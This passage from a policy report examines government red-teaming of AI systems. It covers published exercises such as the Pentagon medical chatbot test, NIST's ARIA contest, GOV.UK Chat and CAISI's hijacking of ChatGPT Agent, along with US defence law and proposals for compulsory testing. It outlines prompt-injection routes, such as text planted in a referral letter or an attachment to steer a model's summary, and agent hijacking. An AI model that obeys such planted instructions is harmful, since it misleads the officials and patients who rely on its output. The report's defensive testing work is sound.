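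A government could get better evidence without waiting for real breaches. It could choose six of twelve similar offices at random, run quarterly exercises there for a year, and then have an unfamiliar red team attack all twelve. This would measure resistance to that red team, not to a hostile state, and a trial this small could detect only a large effect. It would still give stronger evidence than an annual report by the people who run the programme.

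The military record may also become less informative. Legis1 (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office found staff cuts had limited DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing across the 173 weapons programmes on its 2025 list.

### When an exercise is only for show

Some critics think that much AI red-teaming is a performance that lets an organisation look careful. Majumdar and colleagues report and partly share this concern, arguing that red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the problems it finds, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. CSET similarly argues that red-teaming only tries to measure security and does not improve it. People often hear "we will red-team this model" as a promise that the model will be safe.

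Defenders of the practice can reply that measurement is useful in itself. Before SILENTSHIELD, the federal organisation had working security software and presumably believed that somebody was reading its alerts. An unannounced attack was a good way to discover that often nobody was. Defenders can also point out that the organisation made real changes when it removed accounts and rebuilt servers.

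The critics are right about exercises that stop at a report, but their charge is much weaker against a programme that repairs and retests. An outsider can tell the two apart from the office's records, without being an expert in AI. These are the signs of a programme in trouble:

- **The same findings return every quarter.** One return may mean that the vendor is slow. After three, the auditor should ask the owner what has actually changed.
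- **The blue team knows when the attack is coming.** Officers suddenly refuse more applications, or analysts start reading logs that they normally ignore, just before the exercise begins.
- **The scope avoids the important system.** The office tests its public chatbot every quarter and leaves out the licence assistant because it is "too critical to disturb". Sometimes a supplier is the obstacle. DOT&E could not independently test the commercial clouds that held classified military data, although contracts and recent legislation required such tests.
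- **Findings close without a retest.** The record shows a date for the repair and none for a new attack.
- **Accepted risks never expire.** The same note appears each quarter with a later date and nobody more senior has signed it.
- **The red team always fails.** It may face excellent defenders, but it may also have too little time, too few skilled people or a manager who chooses easy attacks.
- **Nobody can halt the system.** The control team can stop the exercise, but no one involved can stop officials from using the assistant.

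An auditor can check the last sign by asking who can switch off the risk scores and when that person last practised doing it. Suppose the red team proves in week 8 that Country X could obtain the machine tools, but the live assistant is still scoring such applications in week 10 because only the minister can switch it off and nobody wants to ask. A real attacker could still use the method the red team found.

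## What governments have published and what they now require

Several governments have published tests of AI meant for public use, and most of these tests checked a language model for bad answers. Recent US defence law covers threats closer to Country X's plan, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, but it doesn't require anyone to attack a working system while its staff defend it.

### The Pentagon's test of medical chatbots

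In January 2025 the Pentagon announced the results of a test of language models for military medicine. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the test for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates the Pentagon's use of AI. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, used three well-known models to summarise clinical notes and answer medical questions. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* reports that they recorded over 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

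That is about four findings per person, but nobody can calculate an attack success rate without the number of attempts. The total also mixes security weaknesses with biased answers, and the two need different fixes.

The participants were volunteers from the military health system. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’*, the organisers told them to imitate real medical work, such as summarising a record or asking for clinical advice, using fictional patients. This is a good way to find mistakes an ordinary doctor would encounter, and clinicians are more likely than security testers to recognise a dangerous summary.

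A state attacker would probably use another route. It might plant text in a referral letter so that the model leaves a serious allergy out of its summary. The published accounts don't describe an attacker of this kind or any medical staff assigned to catch the error.

The organisers hid the models' names during the test to prevent bias. Afterwards, a spokesperson declined to name them and said little about the findings except that some biases were related to demographics. A hospital that uses one of the three models therefore can't tell whether the results apply to its model.

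The CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors. These would make it easy to check each new model for mistakes that earlier models had made. The CDAO was also writing a playbook so other parts of the department could run their own crowdsourced tests.

### Public events in 2024

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three events that Humane Intelligence also helped to run in late 2024. The models used are now at least two years old, so any results are out of date, but an authority could still borrow from the events' designs.

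The largest exercise with a published headcount was part of a NIST pilot called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In September and October 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online contest to produce as many forbidden outputs as possible from three models: a meal planner, a film guide and a travel adviser. They tried to get the travel adviser to make factual errors and suggest nonsensical itineraries.

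The organisers picked a red team from the 30 highest scorers and took it to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, that October. There the testers attacked office software from four companies. Some of the software answered questions from a collection of documents, much as the invented licence assistant does. The testers worked in two teams and looked for failures in six categories of risk from a NIST guide to generative AI. They also had to judge whether the categories were useful to a red team. The US government body that helped organise this event has not been named.

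An open contest is a cheap way to find skilled testers, and a licensing office could recruit the winners of one as long as it vetted them before showing them the assistant. Vetting is needed because entrants to the ARIA contest, for example, only had to be adults living in the United States, and Country X could easily find somebody who qualified.

The third event was a challenge that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held in person and online. Participants looked for cultural and linguistic bias in language models across nine countries and languages. The organisers say the results helped them build new benchmarks. A licensing office could adapt the idea by planting the same hidden instruction in each language its applicants use, since a filter tuned on English documents might miss it in other languages.

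*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* concludes that public events like these produce meaningful results and would work in many countries. Several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence or the Singapore authority, and it gives no success rates that would let a reader check the claim. It argues more persuasively that in-house testers may know too much about the system, adopt the developer's idea of harm and have similar backgrounds.

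### A tabletop exercise for defenders

In 2024, CISA held a four-hour exercise focused on defenders, with more than 50 experts from government and industry, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The participants, who included staff from the NSA, the FBI and OpenAI, talked through how they would respond to a simulated attack involving an AI system and share information about it.

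CISA used the exercise to help write a playbook for such incidents. It also announced a second exercise for later that year, with companies that build AI into critical infrastructure.

A discussion like this can reveal that nobody has the vendor's night-time phone number, or that two agencies each expect the other to warn the public. Like any tabletop exercise, it can't test whether staff would notice the attack. The invented office could hold one cheaply in the first two weeks of a quarter, before the red team starts work.

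### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has repeatedly tested one of its own AI services. DSIT's transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes a chatbot built by the Government Digital Service that answers the public's questions using guidance on the government's website.

Officials from across government "tried their hardest to break the system" before any member of the public could use the chatbot, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Later that year, the agency's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) acknowledged that the developers' internal testing had encountered jailbreaks, in which a user manipulates a model into producing harmful or inappropriate output, and that no language model is immune to them.

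The service has since held two public pilots over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and user trust, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The developers have also run red-team tests with the AI Security Institute and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another government team. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that automatic monitors flag possible problems in the live service for a person to review.

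The Register's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve* reportedly cites 508 adversarial attempts, all of which the chatbot resisted. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the true success rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. But casual attempts by members of the public, such as requests for rude jokes, would be much weaker evidence than attempts by professionals, so the figure means little without knowing who made the attempts.

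The result also wouldn't transfer to an export licence assistant. GOV.UK Chat bases its answers on the government's own guidance, so an outsider has to type an attack into the conversation. An export applicant can instead hide an attack in an attachment, and hidden attacks of this kind succeeded much more often than typed ones in Gray Swan's first competition for AI agents.

GOV.UK Chat has most of what a full exercise needs, including attackers, a live service and people who review alerts. The developers could let the AI Security Institute attack without warning the reviewers, then measure how long it took to get the first correct alarm. The published accounts describe the red-teaming and the monitoring separately, so it is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

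### Government tests of commercial models

Some of the most detailed published findings concern products that governments don't run. In 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, and that the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

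The UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to product fixes, and others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers, the filters that detect harmful content. OpenAI says it also improved its monitoring by testing it against jailbreaks the institute found.

These tests led to repairs, unlike most of the public events. The attack on ChatGPT Agent also supports testing software and AI together, since it combined flaws in both. But the tests covered products before a ministry had connected them to its own records and staff. An authority buying such a product could ask the vendor for the findings and add the attacks to its own list.

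### The published exercises side by side

In the table, "none described" means that the published accounts mention nothing of the kind.

| Exercise | System | Who attacked | Live blue team | State attacker imitated | How it was scored | Details released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon medical test | Three models, two uses | Over 200 clinicians, analysts and others | None described | None described | Count of findings | Total, and general remarks on bias |
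| ARIA contest | Three models in three roles | 457 US residents | None described | None described | Number of forbidden outputs | Design and headcount |
| CAMLIS event | Office software from four companies | Team drawn from the top 30 in the ARIA contest | None described | None described | Failures in six risk categories | Design |
| Singapore challenge | Language models | Participants across nine countries | None described | None described | Harms specific to a language or culture | Design, and data for benchmarks |
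| CISA tabletop | Simulated AI system | The organisers' script | In conversation only | None described | None described | Format and participants |
| GOV.UK Chat | Public chatbot | Officials and the AI Security Institute | Monitors in the live service, not described as part of the attack tests | None described | Accuracy, safety and other measures | User numbers, and a reported count of attempts |
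| ChatGPT Agent | Commercial AI agent | CAISI | None described | None described | Attack success rate | Type of flaw, success rate and repair time |

None of the seven has an entry in every column, and the column for a state attacker is empty. The three-country trial of robotic vehicles in 2023 came closer to testing against a state attacker, because scientists imitated the electronic warfare that a real enemy would use. The list is incomplete and may omit tests published by authorities in the EU, Australia or Japan, or by armed forces since 2025.

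In March 2025, two months after the Pentagon announced its medical results, DARPA complained that the department lacked proper guidelines for AI red teams. The two announcements are compatible, because having two hundred volunteers look for bad answers is different from having a trained team attack a system in operation. None of the other exercises in the table contradicts DARPA's complaint either. DARPA's SABER programme would fill more of the columns if it published its results.

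Some of the gaps would take very little effort to fill. For example, the Pentagon could publish how many attempts produced its 800 findings without naming a model or revealing an attack. Outsiders could then compare the next test with this one.

### What US defence law requires

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has three main sections on securing and assessing the Pentagon's AI.

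*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) is the provision most relevant to attacks. It gave the defence secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cyber security. The policy has to address prompt injection, tampering with models, model extraction, jailbreaks and attacks through suppliers. It also has to set standards for testing and monitoring, but the section doesn't mention red teams or specify how often to test.

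The same section required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well the Pentagon protects its AI and where the gaps are. A brief news search in December 2026 found no public sign of it. The Pentagon may still have delivered the report, because the law requires the secretary to send it to two committees but doesn't require publication. The Pentagon's chief information officer approved an instruction on 31 August, but MeriTalk describes it as guidance on developing software with AI.

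*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary to write a security framework for contractors that develop, store or host AI for the department. The framework must cover data poisoning, theft, tampering and insider threats. It must give priority to the most capable systems, which the most skilled attackers are most likely to want. This is the closest any of the three sections comes to describing a state attacker. The section also requires the secretary to weigh slower AI development against the security benefits. It sets a deadline for a progress update but none for the framework.

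*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) sets the firmest timetable. It requires the Defense Department to set up a team under the head of the CDAO by 1 June 2026. The team has until 1 June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models, and the department must assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. The team closes at the end of 2030, and another part of the department then takes over its work.

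A system counts as major only if compromising it could cause serious harm and it has at least 500 users in the department each year. A program that helps 40 analysts choose targets would not be assessed, however much damage a wrong answer could do. The invented licence assistant would probably be exempt under a similar civilian rule, since few licensing offices have 500 officers. State attackers care about which decisions they can change, so a threshold for user numbers is a poor guide to which systems need testing.

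Other parts of the act may help indirectly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that under Section 1507 the secretary must make a formal certification to Congress before abolishing certain red teams used in operational testing. Section 1534 sets up a task force on AI sandboxes, which could give red teams somewhere safe to work. Section 6601 directs the head of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, but it does not require an exercise.

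In June 2026 President Trump also issued a memorandum on AI for national security. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect it from unauthorised interference, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). These aims can conflict when a test would delay a new system.

### Bills that would add to these duties

The House of Representatives has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would cover near misses as well as actual harm. It would also protect people who report problems in good faith and require annual reports to Congress from 2027 to 2031.

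The Pentagon would have to write a plan for correcting the most serious problems and confirm that any safeguards in the plan were in place before anyone continued to use the system. This is a useful rule, but the draft makes retesting optional, as one possible response.

The same draft, from May 2026, would have the CDAO make new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, with adversarial testing as part of the process. Thirty days is enough to run automated attacks and a list of old attacks, but the invented office needs about three times as long for one complete cycle. The goal would be reasonable if a full exercise followed once the system was in use.

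The draft would also require new policies for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force. These policies would have to include operational testing, ways for people to override the system and a timetable for periodic review. This provision fits decision-support software most closely because it covers systems that advise a human decision-maker.

None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The House passed the bill, including the incident programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate didn't pass its own version, but staff from both chambers began to negotiate a compromise in September. The law firm Holland & Knight, writing in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), thought the bill would probably pass, though not before December. Senator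 Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Disputes over spending could therefore delay AI rules that few people oppose.

A separate Senate bill would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million to tell the department about their security measures and to certify at least every 90 days that the information is still correct (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill requires only reports and certifications, so a company could certify on time for years without anyone testing its system with a simulated attack.

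### Civilian and European rules

A March 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget required US civilian agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affects people's rights or safety. Its April 2025 replacement requires them to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. Such testing can check that a benefits system treats similar claimants alike without covering what a hostile state could do to the system.

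The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their output, including by poisoning their data, once its duties for those systems take effect. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial tests, but these tests cover the model and not the office that uses it.

DORA is still Europe's most demanding rule for this kind of exercise, but it doesn't apply to a licensing office. The nearest UK equivalent for government departments is the GBEST scheme.

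The table compares the American defence provisions with DORA:

| Rule | Adversarial testing | Live defender | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512, in force | Testing standards, with no mention of red teams | Not required | None |
| Section 1513, in force | Not mentioned | Not required | None for tests |
| Section 1533, in force | Test procedures, with no mention of red teams | Not required | One assessment by January 2028, and the team must set periods for validation |
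| House incident programme, proposed | Retesting is optional | Not required | Annual reports |
| House 30-day deployment goal, proposed | Required | Not required | None for repeat tests |
| House policy on AI and the use of force, proposed | Operational testing, with no mention of red teams | Not required | Periodic review |
| DORA, in force for selected financial firms | Required | Required | Normally three years |

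An American agency could comply with all three sections in force without holding a red-team and blue-team exercise. It could also use them to justify one, since an official who must set testing standards for prompt injection can include a live attack.

### Whether to make independent testing compulsory

MITRE's 2024 proposal was stronger because it called for the next US administration to make independent red-team attacks on high-risk AI compulsory. MITRE argued for this partly because updates introduce new weaknesses, so a test done before purchase soon goes out of date. It also cautioned that a system that has passed a test and had its faults repaired is "safer" only in the areas the testers examined.

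MITRE proposed that the administration look for existing expertise in its first 100 days and order agencies to begin testing within six months. Within a year, the administration would start publishing as much as it could through a new centre for sharing information about AI security. MITRE also hoped that government contracts would spread testing to industry, because companies that wanted to sell to the government would have to accept the tests.

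MITRE runs research centres for the government, so a mandate could bring more work to organisations like it. However, it has no shareholders and says it doesn't compete with industry. The three sections of the 2026 act require security policies and an assessment but don't require the assessors to be independent.

Cost is an obvious objection, but MITRE sets it aside in an endnote because, it says, the administration already knew that AI security needs proper funding. The exercises would also be hard to staff. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ, and in 2019 it had ten accredited cyber red teams. If each team did one AI exercise a quarter and nothing else, they could test 40 projects a year. At that rate, testing every project once would take more than seven years.

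Public competitions are cheaper. Gray Swan (2025) paid $171,800 in prizes for its first contest to attack AI agents, less than $3 for each successful attack. That figure excludes the cost of running the contest, and many of the attacks were probably alike. An agency can't open a secret system to the public, so competitions can only help test the commercial models that the system is built on.

A second difficulty is that agencies can keep their test results secret. MITRE wants agencies to publish their test reports where appropriate, but an agency with something to hide can decide that publication is never appropriate. The Pentagon withheld the names of the models in its medical test even though the patients were fictional. Secrecy is still a weak argument against testing, because a team can be independent of a system's owner and still be part of the government. A department could borrow testers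 with security clearance from another department.

Staffing looks like the hardest problem. The head of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, where most posts are empty, led the medical test. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

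The CDAO must also lead the team under Section 1533, which is supposed to have its assessment method ready by June 2027. The law lets the team draw members from across the department, so it could still meet that deadline despite the division's vacancies. But the vacancies make a thorough, hostile test of every major system by 2028 look unlikely.

The Government Accountability Office also questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after its release. The sample is small, and KJZZ notes that some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a project without monitoring after release may have no blue team for an exercise to test.

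A mandate that covered every AI system would probably lead short-staffed agencies to rename their penetration tests as red-team exercises. A narrower mandate could work with existing staff. Each agency could name the five AI systems that a foreign state would most like to corrupt, and an independent team could attack each one once a year while the usual staff defended it. Ten red teams, each running one exercise a quarter, could cover eight agencies.
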